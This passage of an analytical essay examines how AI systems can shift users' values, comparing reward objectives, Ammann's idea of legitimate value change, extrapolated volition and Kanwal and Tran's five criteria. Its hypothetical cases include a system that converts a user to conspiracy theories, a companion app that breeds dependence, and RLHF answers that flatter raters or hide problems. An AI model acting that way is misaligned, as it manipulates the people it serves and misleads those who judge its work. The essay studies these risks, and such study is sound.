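| Privileged reward | That of one self chosen as correct | Depends on which self is chosen | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits almost nothing |

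Some familiar methods resemble the riskier objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks as they come in is close to real-time reward. RLHF is close to final reward when raters judge an answer after reading it, because the answer can influence their judgement by flattering them or hiding a problem. Learning a reward function once and then optimising it for a long time is close to initial reward.

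An AI that serves a person's initial values can still have a reason to change the person, even though it gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it. An AI that serves his initial values pushes him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however miserable he gets. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI.

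The last objective, Pareto-unambiguous desirability, also requires that no other acceptable policy be better for one self and at least as good for the rest. It allows influence that every possible self would welcome, but a single reachable self can block an action by objecting, so in Bob's case only inaction is acceptable. Pettigrew's weighted sum of the selves' values would be a ninth objective, and someone would have to choose the weights.

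### Why a larger state does not settle it

An engineer might suggest putting Bob's values, θ, into the state and using a single reward function, R(s, θ, a). Only the state would then change, and ordinary decision processes already handle that.

To set the rewards, the engineer has to decide which of Bob's preferences count. If she assigns a score of 100 to showing conspiracy theories to a converted Bob, she has adopted real-time reward, and the AI will convert him. If she assigns −100, she has adopted the original Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of these objectives can be written as an ordinary decision process if the state records the whole history. The proof sets the reward to zero at every step except the last, which receives the objective's score for everything that happened. Any of these objectives can therefore be expressed as a fixed reward function, so using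 one doesn't settle which objective the AI should serve.

The rewards alone also can't determine what the system should serve. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Her rewards are identical to Bob's. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let the other system convert Bob, and no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can treat the two cases differently.

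A defender of fixed preferences can reply that Bob's values never changed. He acquired false beliefs, and the AI should serve what he would want with true ones. This is a good reply in Bob's case, but it doesn't cover cases where preferences change without false beliefs. Suppose an AI tutor introduces a woman to string quartets. They bore her at first, but a year later she loves them. Suppose also that a companion app talks to a lonely man every evening. At first he would rather see his friends, but a year later he would rather talk to the app and would be distressed to lose it. Neither of them needs to believe anything false, and both are glad of the change. Most people would still want to distinguish the tutor from the app.

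### Legitimate value change

The researcher Nora Ammann calls a value change legitimate or illegitimate according to the process that produced it, much as people can call an election legitimate without liking the winner. Her "value change problem" is to design AI systems that don't cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann's criterion is how far a person determines the process by which their values change, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. A man who goes to jazz concerts for weeks because he suspects he is missing something meets this criterion, but a cult recruit whose leaders use drugs and psychological pressure to make him love jazz does not. This helps with a difficulty in Callard's account of aspiration, where distinguishing the music student from the cult recruit seemed to require a view about what music is worth, because Ammann can object to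 what the cult did without judging the worth of jazz.

Preventing change can also wrong someone. Ammann worries that a system built around an explicit measure of what people value will draw attention away from whatever the measure omits. For example, an assistant that suggests hobbies by matching a user's recorded interests may never show him anything he could come to value for new reasons. An assistant could also hold someone back through the lag that Tomašev and colleagues modelled.

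Several cases are hard for the criterion:

- A video feed fills with jazz until a viewer becomes obsessed with it. She never sought the music, and the feed was serving the company's interests, but she could have watched something else. Ammann regards this case as partly legitimate and partly not.
- A woman has a child and comes to put family first. She can't stop or reverse the process, yet few people would call the change illegitimate.
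- Alice, in an example from Carroll and colleagues, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it for a burger. If it refuses, she can't redirect the process now. If it agrees, it defeats a plan she made freely.

The tutor passes easily if the woman chose the lessons and can drop them or ask for different music. The app fails if it makes the man feel guilty for logging off. Suppose instead that it doesn't pressure him and he could delete it at any time, but he never wants to because he has become dependent on it. To count this as a failure, Ammann would need to say that self-determination requires some ability to step back and reconsider, and developers would need a way to detect when someone has lost it.

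*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that developers who retrain AI systems on people's judgements should adapt to legitimate changes in moral preferences and may want to ignore illegitimate ones. Developers can reweight the data to reflect legitimate changes, and use methods that tolerate noise when answers merely fluctuate. To choose between these remedies, they need to know why the answers changed, which they can't tell from the answers themselves.

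### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI system should instead serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He was writing about humanity's collective wishes, but the idea also applies to one person.

Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward. It is attractive because it treats what Bob says today as evidence about the target instead of as the target itself. An AI that converted Bob would please the converted Bob, but its score would improve only if a better-informed Bob would also approve. The standard also allows people to change, since they may be moving closer to what they would want on reflection. A defender of fixed preferences could therefore accept it.

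Nobody ever reaches the idealised state, however, so nobody can check the AI's estimate against the person's own answer. There may also be more than one answer. The woman's better-informed self might love quartets, or might have discovered flamenco first and stayed with it. The wish to be a certain kind of person can also change. The lonely man may wish to be someone with many friends before he installs the app and someone who needs nobody a year later, so the result may depend on when the extrapolation starts.

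Most people would guess that the man's idealised self would prefer friends to the app, and this seems right for many users. It is less clear for someone housebound whose friends have died. Developers who apply the standard still have to judge for themselves what each user's idealised self would prefer.

The idealised-self standard also gives little guidance on means. If the woman's idealised self would love quartets, the AI might get her to love them faster by hypnosis than by lessons. A supporter can answer that the idealised self would object to hypnosis. That is plausible, but the objection would then serve the same purpose as Ammann's criterion.

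### Five limits on the course of change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and try to govern how they do so. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over the whole course of their interaction, subject to limits on how it may change her. Their five criteria give mixed results for the tutor and the app.

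| Criterion | What it requires | Tutor | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among a person's wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | Adds conflict while the lessons are dull | Can pass by weakening the wish for friends |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't reject the outcome, judging by her final preferences | Passes | Passes if he has come to prefer the app |
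| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline | Passes if the baseline is a human tutor | Probably fails if the baseline is no app |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Passes | Fails if he comes to believe, wrongly, that his friends dislike him |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it protects her future options | Passes | Fails if he loses touch with his friends while his wishes are still unclear |

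The app could do better than the tutor on the first two criteria. A man who has stopped wanting to see his friends no longer feels torn about staying in, and he approves of the result because he judges it by his final preferences. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, although here it only restricts what the system may do, and other criteria can still rule the app out.

Bounded influence is the criterion most directly aimed at manipulation. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require

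Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t,

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is meant to limit how fast preferences shift.

The second condition limits how far preferences may move from the baseline, not how fast. A shift of 0.3 counts the same whether it takes a day or ten years. The first condition adds up the size of a change over every step it lasts. Suppose the tutor moves the woman's preferences by 0.1 for 500 weeks, and an app causes a craze that moves someone's by 0.5 for 20 weeks. The tutor's change uses 50 units of the budget and the craze uses 10. A designer who wanted to limit speed could instead cap how much Δ changes from one week to the next.

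The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education. An AI tutor could then cultivate a taste if a human tutor would have done much the same. A company could similarly propose a close human friend as the baseline for its companion app, since people become attached to friends too. Critics would have to explain why that comparison is wrong, perhaps because friends have their own needs and introduce people to other friends. Kanwal and Tran also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

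The empowerment criterion separates the two cases best. The woman can still enjoy everything she enjoyed before, and now quartets as well, while the man's friends may stop calling. But the criterion applies most strongly when the system is unsure what the man wants. As he grows more dependent, his wishes become easier to predict, so the protection weakens just when he needs it. Applying the criterion regardless of the system's uncertainty would help, but it would also obstruct people who knowingly give up options, as a monk does.

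Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the limits or the measure of distance, and say that setting them involves moral commitments as well as evidence. Their proposal is more a list of things to measure than a solution, but it is more useful than a single satisfaction score because it can show which tests the app passes and which it fails.

### What users can report

Users may not notice that a system is influencing them. Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people's opinions of the models didn't predict whose values shifted. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists how to distinguish genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question. These results suggest that users' ratings of the assistant won't answer it.

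Developers could learn more by comparing users with similar people who don't have the system, as Rahman and colleagues compared people who talked to a model with people who only read a fixed text. They could also ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly express such wishes, because its reward functions score what the AI does and not the change from one θ to another. The woman could say at the start that she hopes to love quartets, and the man that he wants company until he has made more friends. A year later, developers could see from the app's record that it had failed him by his own earlier standard, even if he no longer minded.

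That standard shouldn't always be decisive, since people learn things they couldn't have anticipated. A month without the app would give some further evidence, as moving back to the country does in Elster's test. If the man were relieved and began seeing his friends again, his earlier contentment would look like dependence. If he wanted the app back, the result would be harder to interpret, because people miss both what they love and what they are addicted to.
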